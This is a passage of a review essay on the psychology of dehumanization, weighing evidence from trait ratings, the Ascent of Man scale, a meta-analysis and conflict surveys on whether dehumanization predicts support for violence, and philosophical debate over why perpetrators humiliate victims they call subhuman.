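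Another difference is that Enock and colleagues chose right-wing Brexit voters, to give dehumanization the best chance of appearing, whereas Vaes recruited UK residents of any political view. In his second study, only the 22 right-wing participants preferred UK nationals to immigrants. Political views made no detectable difference to the humanness result, but with so few right-wing participants, the study could have detected only a large difference.

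Using each participant's own humanness ratings is harder to assess. In earlier work, Vaes and a colleague told people that certain traits were typical of either their own group or another. People judged the same traits more human when told they were typical of their own group. Ratings from a separate sample would miss this tendency, so there is good reason to ask each participant. But the tendency also means that a correlation may arise because people redefine "human" to suit their own group, without denying the other group anything.

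Stereotypes are another possible explanation. In both studies the effect was stronger for undesirable traits, and in the study about robots desirable traits showed essentially no effect. Vaes thinks people excuse their own group's faults as "only human". But British participants who are critical of their country may see its people as arrogant and cynical, and immigrants' faults, if any, as a lack of polish or education. Arrogance and cynicism happen to score high on humanness, so participants could produce Vaes's result by repeating two stereotypes, without considering how human anyone is. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the analysis with an outgroup whose stereotypical faults are arrogance and cynicism.

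### Measures without word lists

Vaes and colleagues concede that lists of characteristics mislead when something else about the target explains the ratings. For example, adults would credit children with fewer traits that involve advanced thinking because children have fewer of them, so the ratings wouldn't show that adults dehumanize children.

The experiments with upside-down faces and the EEG studies of dolls avoid this problem because they measure recognition or brain activity instead of trait ratings, so flattering words can't produce the differences. These measures make it less likely that all of the field's findings come from a poor choice of adjectives.

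Dislike could still explain these results. People may look less carefully at faces they find unpleasant or uninteresting, which could make a doll stand out less. To tell dislike from dehumanization, researchers would need to compare groups that participants like equally but consider unequally human, or groups they consider equally human but like unequally.

### Which claims survive

People often deny outgroups refinement, hope and remorse. The York group reproduced much of this pattern and disputes only what it means. The pattern can have serious consequences even if it is just prejudice. If jurors wrongly believe a defendant is incapable of remorse, he may receive a longer sentence, whether or not they also think he is less human.

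Low scores on a short list of admirable traits or emotions do not show dehumanization. Nor can we infer from such scores that people will help less or punish more harshly, at least in the cases the York group tested. Brennan and colleagues studied only criminals, and they say they are not arguing that trait-based dehumanization never occurs.

One way to defend the older findings is to change the definition of dehumanization. Kteily and Landry proposed in 2022 that people dehumanize someone when they see that person as falling short of the ideal human. People seen as corrupt or spiteful would then count as dehumanized. Brennan and colleagues object that almost any criticism would qualify, including criticism of people we love. Their objection seems right, because we could not then tell whether dehumanization has any effects that dislike does not.

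Vaes's studies are the better reason to think that the subtle measures detect something besides dislike. But the studies covered one outgroup in one country and didn't measure helping or harm, so we don't know whether what the measures detect beyond dislike affects how people behave.

The York experiments also leave mind denial largely untested, because they covered personality and emotions rather than basic capacities such as feeling pain or hunger. These capacities are not virtues, so someone who rates a stranger's pain as weaker than his own is not obviously insulting the stranger. He may still give the low rating because he dislikes the stranger and would rather not pity him, but a higher rating would not be a compliment.

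## Does openly rating a group as less human go with support for violence?

Researchers can avoid arguments about which traits and emotions are human by asking people directly how human a group is. The question is also closer to the open contempt of wartime propaganda. But as with the subtle measures, the answers may reflect dislike rather than a belief that the group is less human. A respondent who hates a group may call its members subhuman as an insult, much as someone calls a rude driver a pig while knowing he is human.

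### The Ascent scale

The best-known measure of open dehumanization comes from *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015). Respondents see the familiar picture of human evolution, in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. They read that "people can vary in how human-like they seem", and that some seem highly evolved while others seem "no different than lower animals". They then use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how evolved they consider the average member of each group to be. Researchers usually subtract the rating of the other group from the rating of the respondent's own group, so a larger gap means more dehumanization.

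In the first study, 172 Americans rated how evolved they considered 13 groups to be. They rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans, but South Koreans, Chinese people and Mexican immigrants lower. They rated Arabs 10.6 points below Americans and Muslims 14.0 points below. Later studies found larger gaps for some groups. The median in this table is the gap for the respondent in the middle of the sample.

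| Respondents | Group rated | Average gap | Median gap | A quarter of respondents had a gap of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 | 20 |
| Americans, after the Boston Marathon bombings | Arabs | 15.6 | 0 | 25 |
| Non-Muslim Britons, after two Muslim converts murdered a soldier | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 | 20 | 50 |
| Americans | Members of the Islamic State (ISIS) | 37.0 | 29 | 71.8 |

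In both samples that rated Arabs, at least half of the Americans considered them no less human than Americans. The average gap of about ten points therefore comes from a large minority who rated Arabs much lower, not from a typical American rating them slightly lower. These figures fit Kteily's statement in Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* that such views are extreme but "not limited to a fringe".

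People who rate a group as less human also tend to approve of some groups dominating others, a preference for hierarchy that psychologists call social dominance orientation. The University of Minnesota's *Jeffry Simpson on the Perpetration of Dehumanization* summarizes a review of 96 studies from 2021 to 2025 that also linked this preference to dehumanizing others.

### What a low rating means

People's answers on the scale are fairly stable. When 57 Americans rated Arabs again after four months, their two scores correlated at *r* = 0.60. For the trait lists of the dual model, the correlations were −0.02 for human uniqueness and 0.24 for human nature, so those lists hardly measured a lasting opinion.

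The instructions say that some people resemble lower animals, so Kteily and colleagues tested whether this invited low ratings. They showed the scale without instructions to 96 other Americans, who gave Americans 91.0 on average, Europeans 91.1 and Muslims 77.5, almost the same as before. According to *Salience Matters*, other researchers found that mentioning evolution in the instructions, changing where the slider started, and showing the groups together or one at a time also made no difference.

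However, a group's rating can depend on which other groups are on the list. In the first of two experiments in *Salience Matters*, 180 students at a Canadian university rated Arabs along with Canadians and five other groups. Some students saw mostly Western groups, such as Germans and Australians, some saw mostly groups that often face discrimination, such as Syrians and Somalis, and some saw a mixture. The ratings of Arabs did not differ significantly between the lists. In the second experiment, the researchers left Canadians off the lists, and another 176 students rated Arabs significantly lower when all the other groups were Western.

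If ratings reflect a settled belief about whether Arabs are human, they should not depend on whether Swedes appear on the same survey page. Respondents may instead be comparing the groups' social and political development, which the word "evolved" can easily suggest. Most studies also have respondents rate their own group. The experiment found no effect in that case, but with a sample of 180 it could have missed a modest one.

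Ratings also depend on how people enter them. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, Markowitz and Slovic (2021) had 672 Americans rate illegal immigrants either with a slider or by clicking on one of the five figures. Converted to percentages, the ratings averaged 91.1 with the slider and 95.8 with clicking (*d* = 0.28). Markowitz and Slovic suggest that choosing a figure makes people think harder. People who click also have to pick a more ape-like figure to rate anyone below fully human, while people using the slider can stop slightly short of the end. A slider rating of 95 may therefore be careless rather than dehumanizing.

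Markowitz and Slovic also questioned the 125 people who had rated illegal immigrants as less than fully evolved. Only about half of the Republicans among them, and a seventh of the Democrats, agreed that illegal immigrants "are inferior to other people". Some may have been embarrassed to admit it after the researchers pointed out what their rating implied. Others may never have meant by their rating that illegal immigrants are inferior.

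Respondents may also read the scale as a question about bodies or habits. In *Blatant Dehumanization of People with Obesity*, Kersbergen and Robinson (2019) found that 101 Americans rated "Americans" 88 on average and "Obese Americans" 79. That gap is nearly as large as the one for Arabs, though no war or terrorist campaign could explain it. It may reflect contempt, but the scale's picture of changing body shapes could also lead people to judge obese people's physique.

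To find out what the ratings reflect, Kteily and colleagues compared them with ratings of specific traits. Americans who placed ISIS lower on the scale also tended to see its members as less mature and responsible (*r* = −0.43), less rational (−0.41) and more primitive (0.39). The ratings were almost uncorrelated with seeing them as passive (−0.06). The scale therefore seems to measure animalistic dehumanization better than mechanistic. All the traits with the strongest correlations are also insults, so these results don't show whether people who gave low ratings saw the group as less human or just thought badly of it.

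### After an attack

Two months before the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, Americans rated Arabs 10.8 points less human than themselves. The gap was 15.6 points soon after the attack and 10.1 points six months later. Subtle measures of dehumanization showed no significant rise. Each figure comes from a different sample, but the pattern suggests that open dehumanization responds to events.

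Most of the increase came from higher ratings of Americans rather than lower ratings of Arabs. People may have been expressing solidarity with their own country more than a new belief about other groups. But respondents who more strongly suspected Islamic terrorism tended to rate Arabs lower (*r* = −0.33). The attack may have lowered their opinion of Arabs, or they may have suspected Muslims because they already thought badly of Arabs.

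People who rated Arabs as less human also agreed more with a message, adapted from Twitter, that Muslims had bombed Boston and that the planet should "wipe them off this world". The standardized coefficient was 0.51 in an analysis that included the subtle measures. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how threatening respondents found Arabs. Few people agreed with the message, and its average rating was 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

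A group that suffers an attack may also conclude that its enemies see it as less than human, a belief called meta-dehumanization. This belief could prolong the conflict because people who think an enemy sees them as animals may come to see the enemy the same way. The enemy may notice, feel dehumanized in turn and respond with more hostility. Kteily and Bruneau argue in *Darker Demons of Our Nature* that blatant dehumanization promotes vicious cycles of conflict.

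During the 2014 Gaza war, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians and found that each side dehumanized the other to a similar, extreme degree. Dehumanization was about as closely linked to hostility among Israelis as among Palestinians, despite Israel's much greater military power. This pattern could come from a cycle in which each side reacts to the other's opinion of it, but surveys taken during a single war cannot show that. Fear and grief could have led both sides to the same view separately.

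### An experiment with electric shocks

Surveys also can't show whether dehumanizing a group makes people more willing to hurt it. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested this more directly in a 1975 experiment. As Kteily and colleagues describe it, participants played the part of teachers who gave electric shocks to groups of students they could not see. They chose stronger shocks for a group after the experimenter had described it in dehumanizing terms.

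Unlike most later studies, the experiment measured what people did. But Landry and colleagues point out that participants heard the group called a "rotten, animalistic bunch", or heard a neutral description. "Animalistic" likens the students to animals, while "rotten" only calls them bad. Hearing this probably made participants like the group less, and dislike alone could explain the stronger shocks. Bandura and his colleagues did not measure how much participants disliked the group.

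A better test would compare the "animalistic" description with one that is equally insulting but clearly human, such as "a rotten, dishonest bunch". If participants still chose stronger shocks for the "animalistic" group, dislike would be a much less likely explanation. The researchers would still have to check that both descriptions made people dislike the students equally.

### Combining 120 studies

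Landry and colleagues tried to separate dehumanization from dislike in three ways. The first was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They included studies that had measured support for violence along with blatant dehumanization, dislike or both. This gave them 120 studies with 128,022 participants, far more than if they had used only the few designed to compare dehumanization with dislike.

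Dehumanization correlated with support for violence at *r* = 0.35, and dislike did so at 0.16. Dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at 0.40. To see what each contributes when the other stays the same, we can use the formula for a regression with two predictors. For dehumanization it is:

β = (0.35 − 0.16 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.34

The subtraction removes the part of the link that dislike accounts for. Swapping 0.35 and 0.16 in the calculation gives a coefficient of only 0.02 for dislike. Landry and colleagues used a more elaborate method that estimates the correlations jointly, and found 0.30 for dehumanization (margin of error 0.21 to 0.42) and 0.04 for dislike (−0.09 to 0.15). Dislike no longer predicted support for violence once the analysis included dehumanization.

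This would be a striking result if the studies had measured dislike well. However, 63 percent of the results for dislike came from measures of general negative feeling, such as a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate how cold or warm they feel towards a group. Someone can feel cold towards a rival football club without hating anyone. The correlation with support for violence depended heavily on which kind of dislike the researchers had measured:

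| Measure of dislike | Correlation with support for violence |
|---|---|
| General negative feeling | 0.09 |
| Intense emotions, such as anger or hatred | 0.25 |
| Prejudiced attitudes, such as racism or homophobia | 0.33 |

The figure for prejudiced attitudes is almost as high as the one for dehumanization. If we replace 0.16 with 0.33 in the formula and assume that the overlap with dehumanization stays at 0.40, the coefficients become 0.26 for dehumanization and 0.23 for dislike. This calculation is rough, since prejudice may overlap with dehumanization more than a cold feeling does. It suggests that dehumanization would still matter, but that dislike would matter nearly as much. The gap between 0.30 and 0.04 therefore reflects the use of thermometers to measure dislike as much as it reflects the role of dislike itself.

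The link between dehumanization and support for violence seems solid. It was about as strong whether researchers used the Ascent scale or another measure, and it did not depend on study quality. Landry and colleagues found little sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The coefficient for dehumanization stayed between 0.25 and 0.34 when they controlled for any one of five other characteristics, including an aggressive personality, conservatism and a preference for hierarchy. Nearly half of the 88 sources were the team's own data sets, but the correlations held when the team removed the unpublished ones.

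Dehumanization seemed more closely linked to support for severe violence than for minor harm. It correlated at 0.37 with support for killing and at 0.13 with support for minor harm, such as hitting. Dislike correlated at 0.13 with support for killing and at 0.22 with support for minor harm. This pattern fits the old theory that dehumanization matters most for massacres, but the differences by severity were not statistically significant.

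The evidence is also limited because 97 percent of the results came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Most participants were therefore judging distant enemies or minorities while living in a rich country at peace.

### Seven samples from four conflicts

Landry and colleagues addressed both problems with new surveys of 3,773 people. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other in November and early December 2023, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Israelis and Palestinians did so about a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, while Israel was bombing Gaza. Hindus and Muslims in India rated each other in March 2024. Americans rated Islamic terrorists, paedophiles and the Russian soldiers who had invaded Ukraine.

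The researchers combined respondents' Ascent ratings of the group with how much they agreed with statements such as that its members "don't seem truly human". For Indian Muslims, they used only the statements. They measured dislike much more thoroughly than earlier studies. Respondents reported how cold they felt towards the group, how much contempt, anger, disgust and hatred they felt, and how immoral and unintelligent they thought its members were. Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians also reported how many negative traits the group had and how distant and incomprehensible it seemed.

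The questions were about extreme violence. Americans said whether they wanted to execute or "annihilate" the group. Russians and Ukrainians gave their views on war crimes, such as shooting captured soldiers. Israelis and Palestinians gave their views on killing everyone on the other side. Hindus and Muslims said whether they supported killing the other religion's extremists.

The coefficient *β* in the table comes from an analysis that included all the available measures of dislike. The last two columns concern people who rated the group 70 or lower on the Ascent scale.

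| Respondents | Simple correlation with support for violence | *β* | Rated the group 70 or less | Of those, said they meant it literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (396) | 0.64 | 0.36 | 55% | 58% |
| Russians (548) | 0.48 | 0.25 | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians (534) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis (900) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 38% | 54% |
| Palestinians (426) | 0.54 | 0.35 | not reported | not asked |
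| Indian Hindus (484) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 20% | 56% |
| Indian Muslims (485) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 13% | 56% |
| All samples | not reported | 0.31 | 35% | 59% |

Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample, even among people with the same scores for dislike. This is much better evidence than the meta-analysis, because the researchers measured hatred and contempt instead of relying on coldness. The results also make it unlikely that the link is limited to Western students and online volunteers.

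The coefficients are weaker evidence that dehumanization matters more than dislike. Landry and colleagues compared dehumanization with each of the other predictors separately and found it significantly stronger in 69 percent of the comparisons and never significantly weaker. But anger, disgust, hatred and a belief that the group is evil overlap a great deal. When overlapping measures enter the same analysis, their shared effect is split among them, so each can look unimportant even if dislike as a whole matters a lot. Dehumanization had only one measure, so its effect wasn't split this way. A fairer test would compare it with all the dislike measures together.

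Landry and colleagues suggest that the caste system may partly explain the low coefficient among Hindus. The outcome measured may also have contributed, because a Hindu who thinks Muslims are fully human might still want the state to kill violent extremists, whereas it is harder to respect a people's humanity and want to kill all of them.

The Palestinian results are especially uncertain because the sample was not representative and 83 percent of those who began the survey dropped out. Those who stayed resembled those who left in age, education and ties to Gaza, but the two groups may have differed in their opinions.

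Enemies don't always dehumanize each other equally. In the war in Ukraine, far more Ukrainians than Russians gave the other side a low rating, although Russia was the invader. Open dehumanization can therefore be common among the victims of aggression, and finding it in a survey doesn't show who started the violence.

### Insult or belief?

Landry and colleagues tested whether people who place a group near the ape are only insulting it, as critics suspect. They questioned the 1,180 respondents who had given a rating of 70 or less, though a programming error left out the Palestinians. Fifty-nine percent said they believed the group's members were "in some sense" truly less than human. The other option was to say that they considered the group fully human and had wanted to express some other attitude.

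Of the people who gave low ratings, 59 percent said they meant them literally. Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that about one in five respondents overall both gave a low rating and said they meant it literally. That share was nearly half among Ukrainians and about 6 percent among Russians.

Respondents who chose the literal meaning supported violence 0.41 points more on a seven-point scale than those who said they were speaking metaphorically, even when their Ascent ratings and level of dislike were the same. This suggests that it matters whether people believe the group is less human or are only insulting it. But respondents were asked which they meant after they had given their views on violence. Someone who had just approved of killing prisoners may have found it easier to say that the prisoners weren't really human than to admit he was exaggerating.

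The phrase "in some sense" is also broad. A person who thinks terrorists are biologically human but lack a conscience could honestly choose the literal answer. Respondents' written explanations fit this reading. Many called the group evil, or said that its members lacked self-restraint, reason or feeling. Those who chose the literal answer described the group as depraved by nature more often than the others did, and used more words connected with impurity. Many of them apparently meant more than an insult, but they did not necessarily believe that their enemies belong to another species.

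### Showing that enemy soldiers feel remorse

It would be unethical to persuade people that a real group is subhuman and then see whether they support killing its members, so Landry and colleagues instead tried to make a dehumanized group seem more human. They randomly assigned 341 of 753 Americans to read a news article and watch videos about Russian soldiers in Ukraine. Some soldiers had disobeyed orders to advance, and others regretted the invasion or felt guilty for having "acted like Nazis". The other 412 Americans saw nothing. Everyone then rated Russian soldiers and said whether Ukraine should commit war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

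The article and videos reduced dehumanization (*d* = 0.48) and support for war crimes (*d* = 0.40, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale). Because participants were assigned at random, we can be confident that the article and videos changed their answers. We can be less sure that support for war crimes fell because the soldiers seemed more human, since participants also disliked the soldiers less on every measure.

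The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes that might have produced it. For dehumanization, the analysis has two steps.

1. It estimates how much the article and videos lowered dehumanization.
2. It estimates how strongly dehumanization predicts support for war crimes among people who saw the same material and dislike the soldiers equally, then multiplies the two figures.

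The total effect on support for war crimes was −0.33 in standardized units, and the indirect effect through dehumanization was −0.24, larger than through any kind of dislike. However, random assignment supports a causal reading of only the first step, from the treatment to dehumanization. The second step, from dehumanization to support for war crimes, is a correlation between answers that people gave in the same sitting. Some participants may have turned against executing prisoners first and then rated the soldiers as more human to match.

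Another result suggests that the analysis could not separate the routes cleanly. In the route through general negative feeling, disliking the soldiers less implausibly appeared to make people support war crimes more. Results like this can appear when measures overlap so much that the analysis depends on unusual people, such as those who feel warmly towards the soldiers but still consider them immoral and subhuman. The exact figure for dehumanization is therefore less trustworthy too.

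Landry and colleagues also found that the individual questions fell into three groups, one about humanness, one about emotions and immorality, and one about intelligence. That supports treating dehumanization as distinct from dislike. Part of the separation may come from wording, since questions that all use the word "human" tend to get similar answers.

The article and videos may also have changed people's minds without changing how human the soldiers seemed. A soldier who refuses to advance is less guilty and less dangerous than one who obeys, so most people would object more to executing him, however human they think he is. The researchers asked how immoral the soldiers were, but not how much blame they deserved for the war or how great a threat they posed. A study could test this explanation by making soldiers seem human but no less guilty, for example by showing some participants soldiers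 who love their children and miss home but fully support the invasion.

### Approving of violence and taking part in it

All the outcomes Landry and colleagues measured are opinions, which they call a key limitation. The surveys don't show who would commit violence themselves. Opinions still matter because governments at war depend on public support and soldiers notice what people at home will tolerate.

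The few studies that measure behaviour mostly involve small sums of money. In one of Kteily and colleagues' studies, Americans received a dollar and could give any part of it to civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen. Those who rated Arabs as less human gave less (*β* = −0.23), but the link was only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for prejudice. In the same study, dehumanization predicted support for torture and for bombing whole countries, but not significantly after the same adjustment. In the British study and the study of ISIS, it predicted similar attitudes even after accounting for prejudice.

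Kersbergen and Robinson let people choose whether a small donation went to an animal charity or a human one. In an American sample of 597, 40 percent chose the human charity when it helped US citizens in general, but only 16 percent did when it helped obese citizens. They repeated the experiment with 374 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a charity that aimed to prevent early deaths. The corresponding figures were 48 and 43 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first result may have had more to do with what people thought of a campaign for obese citizens than with whether they considered obese people human.

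Webber (2014) doubted that earlier studies had shown that dehumanization causes violent behaviour. Nobody can ethically run an experiment in which participants kill people, so Webber studied the killing of insects and varied how human they seemed. The killing is real, but most people don't need to see an insect in any particular way to kill it. Landry and colleagues suggest using archives to study past violence. The archives would need to record what the attackers thought of their victims before the attack, because what they say afterwards may be an excuse.

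## Does cruelty require seeing the victim as human?

The Nazis called Jews vermin, but they also accused them of crimes and punished them in humiliating ways, and people don't try to humiliate vermin. David Livingstone Smith calls this the paradox of dehumanization. In the cases researchers cite most often, perpetrators seem to attribute distinctively human traits to their victims. Some critics conclude that dehumanization explains much less cruelty than most psychologists think.

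### The argument from humiliation

These critics include the philosophers Kate Manne and Kwame Anthony Appiah, the psychologist Paul Bloom, and Johannes Lang of the Danish Institute for International Studies. Their arguments differ in detail but share a core:

1. People who commit atrocities often humiliate their victims, punish them or take revenge on them.
2. These acts make sense only if the victim can understand what is happening to him or answer for what he has done.
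3. Perpetrators think that only human beings can do this.
4. Many perpetrators therefore see their victims as human.

Manne (2016), in *Humanism*, quotes Appiah's remark that persecutors may liken their victims to cockroaches or germs but "acknowledge their victims' humanity in the very act of humiliating" them. Appiah adds that the killers often explain why their victims deserve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lang similarly argues that guards in Nazi concentration camps wanted power over the prisoners' inner lives, and so must have recognized that the prisoners had inner lives.

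Manne also explains why recognizing someone's humanity need not make us kind. A person who can love or help us can also compete with us, despise us or betray us. We are hostile to rivals and traitors because of what they can think and choose. Her main example is Elliot Rodger, who committed a massacre in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. In a video, he complained that the women of a sorority had ignored him in favour of other men, and told them, "I will punish you all for it." He hated these women for having preferences, which an object cannot have.

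Some philosophers cite George Orwell's account of an incident in the Spanish Civil War as evidence that seeing the enemy as human restrains violence. Orwell didn't shoot at a soldier partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, and so looked like "a fellow-creature". Manne suggests instead that the man looked too ridiculous and helpless to be an enemy. Her reading is plausible, since Orwell presumably already knew that the enemy soldiers were human.

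Manne extends the argument to wartime propaganda. In 1942 the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg told Red Army soldiers that "the Germans are not human beings", in a pamphlet that reached more than a million of them. The army's political department expected soldiers who truly hated the enemy to find German women repulsive. Soviet soldiers went on to rape at least two million German women, although Stalin and other leaders worried that the soldiers' brutality would harm the war effort. Manne doubts that men who saw Germans as loathsome beasts would have behaved this way. Some Red Army soldiers may still have believed the propaganda about German soldiers without applying it to women.

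The critics don't deny that dehumanization can lead to violence. In *The Psychology of Cruelty*, a Philosophy Talk radio discussion, a host suggested that people who bomb cities see their victims as less than human. Bloom agreed that some violence happens this way, but said that degradation, humiliation and torture require recognizing the victim's humanity.

The weakest step in the argument is the premise that perpetrators think only humans can understand or deserve punishment. A Christian can believe that the Devil would understand and deserve his punishment without believing that he is human. Humiliating someone is good evidence that the perpetrator thinks the victim has a mind, but weaker evidence that the perpetrator considers the victim human in every sense.

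### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested how denying a victim's mind affects two kinds of violence. Instrumental violence is harming people to achieve something else, without particularly wanting to hurt them. Moral violence is harming people because they seem to deserve it. The researchers predicted that denying a victim's mind would make instrumental violence easier by weakening sympathy, but would not encourage moral violence, because a mindless victim can't deserve or understand it.

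In five online experiments, Americans rated victims' ability to plan, feel pain, and experience emotions such as love and hatred. In the first, with 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (*r* = −0.39). But how much mind people saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of executing the murderers and killing the soldiers in war (*r* = −0.01).

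These practices differ in many ways, so the second experiment used only drone strikes. Among participants who read about strikes that killed Iraqi civilians, those who saw less mind in the civilians approved of the strikes more (*r* = −0.34). Among those who read about strikes on Islamic State terrorists, the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant. The two correlations differed significantly (*p* = 0.02), but each condition had about fifty people, so the true correlation for terrorists could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4.

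The third experiment varied the description of the victim. Its 363 participants imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for two million dollars or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was "a man". Others read that he was a 29-year-old called John who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to break it as punishment averaged 4.04 for the anonymous man and 4.13 for John.

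Of the five experiments, only this one tests whether dehumanizing a victim causes violence, and its result is weak. The description mattered more when money was the motive, but that difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086). Calling someone "a man" also leaves out details about him without denying that he has a mind. Participants in the punishment condition already knew something important about the stranger, so his name and personality may have added less.

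The last two experiments reversed the question and tested whether planning to hurt someone changes how much mind he seems to have. Participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for ten dollars or because the stranger was evil and enjoyed making others suffer. Control groups read about the same strangers without imagining any harm. The table shows how much mind participants saw in the stranger, on a scale from 1 to 5.

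| Stranger and motive | No harm imagined | Harm imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, harmed for money | 4.46 | 3.91 |
| Awake and evil, harmed as punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Asleep, harmed for money | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Asleep and evil, harmed as punishment | 2.98 | 3.60 |

People who imagined hurting an ordinary stranger for money saw less mind in him, while those who imagined punishing a sleeping villain saw more, as if they needed him to understand the punishment. In both experiments, the effect of imagining harm depended significantly on the motive. This is better evidence than the thumb experiment, though imagining a pinprick is very different from committing an atrocity.

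### Did the experiments test the right kind of dehumanization?

Participants did rate the terrorists as less capable of love and compassion, at 3.65 compared with 4.78 for the civilians on the same scale. That rating did not predict support for drone strikes, but it suggests that people can see an enemy as fully able to plan and suffer while denying him part of what they value in human beings.

Fincher, Kteily and Bruneau objected in 2018 that Rai's team had tested only mind denial. Studies using other measures of dehumanization have linked it to punitive violence too. For example, Americans who placed terrorists and paedophiles closer to the ape on the Ascent scale were more willing to execute them. Bastian and colleagues found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards a criminal also dehumanized him more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37.

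In *Reply to Fincher et al.* (2018), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham said they had chosen a narrow definition because broader measures mix the denial of human capacities with insults, which makes it hard to separate dehumanization from outrage. They added that the critics accepted their findings about minds.

Both sides seem to be right. Someone who wants a terrorist executed may call him subhuman and still think he plans carefully and feels pain. The experiments are evidence against the idea that people must deny a victim's mind before they punish him. They leave open whether people deny him some other part of humanity, and there are three theories about what that part is.

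### Believing that the victim is both

Nazi antisemitism is a hard case for any such theory, because Nazi ideology portrayed Jews both as subhuman and as criminals clever enough to plot to rule the world. Smith argues that Nazis often held both beliefs at once, because they could not help seeing the Jews in front of them as human beings. In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), Smith traces the belief that victims are subhuman to our habit of deferring to experts, as when we accept a physicist's word that a solid chair is mostly empty space. If supposed experts say that a group only looks human, people may believe them while still seeing its members as human.

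On Smith's account, the victim seems monstrous because he appears to be both human and subhuman, which should be impossible. Smith compares him to a werewolf, which is horrifying where a wolf is only dangerous. He thinks this contradiction inspires the worst atrocities, so evidence that perpetrators recognized their victims as human doesn't count against his theory. The yellow star fits the theory fairly well. The Nazis made Jews wear it because they could not reliably tell Jews from other Germans by looking, and Smith argues that they believed the supposed subhumanity lay in a hidden essence.

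Critics think it is simpler to assume that perpetrators know their victims are human and use "vermin" as an insult. Smith replies that people often hold inconsistent beliefs, and that we should take seriously what perpetrators say. Wilhelm Bayer, a paediatrician charged after the war over the murder of 56 children in a Nazi programme that killed disabled people, argued that crimes against humanity "can only be committed against people" and that the children did not qualify. Bayer had an obvious reason to say this in his own defence. Statements by Werner Catel, another doctor in the programme, are harder to dismiss. He called such children "monsters" in a 1962 book, and in 1964 he told the magazine Der Spiegel that they would never become human.

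These statements are good evidence that some killers literally denied their victims' humanity. They do less to resolve the paradox, which arises when perpetrators blame and humiliate their victims. The doctors killed the children by gas, injection or starvation, but nothing in Smith's account suggests that they wanted to punish the children.

Smith's theory is also hard to test, because it can explain opposite behaviors after the fact. If a guard humiliates a prisoner, that can be explained by his belief that the prisoner is human, and if he kills the prisoner as he would a pest, that can be explained by his belief that the prisoner isn't. To be testable, the theory would have to predict when each belief takes over.

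Smith thinks people mainly demonize the men of a group, because men seem more physically threatening. He knows of no Nazi propaganda that depicts a Jewish woman as less than human. This might answer Manne's question about mass rape, since soldiers could see enemy men as monsters without seeing the women that way. But the Nazis murdered Jewish women and children too, so the demonization of men can't explain the whole genocide.

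### A moral meaning of "human"

Ben Phillips avoids the contradiction by distinguishing between being biologically human and being a "true human". In *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, he argues that being a true human mainly requires a deep commitment to good moral values. In an earlier experiment, participants tended to agree that Xanthon, a kind, generous alien, was a true human despite his biology.

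Phillips suggests that the Nazis likewise knew that Jews were biologically human but considered them too evil and corrupt to be truly human. This would explain why the Nazis humiliated and punished them, since an evil being can understand such treatment and seem to deserve it.

Johannes Steizinger's work on Nazi ideology offers some historical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that some ideologues combined a biological concept of humanity with the idea of a human "race-soul", which they thought Jews lacked. But these ideologues believed the race-soul gave people the ability to create a culture and a collective identity, which is quite different from a commitment to being good. They may therefore not have had the same second meaning of "human" in mind as Phillips's participants.

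In Kteily and Landry's ideal-human account, how far someone falls short of the ideal depends on which traits he seems to lack and how important each trait is to it. A Nazi who cared more about moral character than intelligence could therefore admit that Jews were intelligent and still rank them far below other people. The account resolves the paradox easily, perhaps too easily, because a person can fall far short of an ideal and still be fully human.

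### Is all serious condemnation dehumanizing?

Bloom objects that Phillips's theory makes the term "dehumanization" too broad, much as Brennan and colleagues objected to the ideal-human definition. If thinking someone evil is enough to dehumanize him, because an ideal person would not be evil, then the term covers "everything from prejudicial attitudes to moral condemnation", and a judge who calls a murderer wicked would be dehumanizing him.

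Phillips answers that a true human is not the same as an ideal one. He points out that an obedient, friendly dog may be closer to the ideal dog than a disobedient one, but isn't more doglike. To test whether people make a similar distinction about humans, he asked 204 participants to compare two men by rating each from 0 to 100. Michael has never done anything wrong, while William tries to do right but has sometimes lied, cheated or manipulated people.

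| Question | Michael, morally perfect | William, sometimes fails |
|---|---|---|
| How far is he an ideal human? | 75.7 | 56.3 |
| How far is he a true human? | 64.8 | 83.8 |

Participants also tended to agree that, in a sense, William was more "humanlike" than Michael (5.37 on a seven-point scale). Those asked whether Michael was more humanlike tended to disagree (2.52). In a second study, Phillips asked 108 people to imagine that Michael was the ideal human and William a true one, and found the same pattern.

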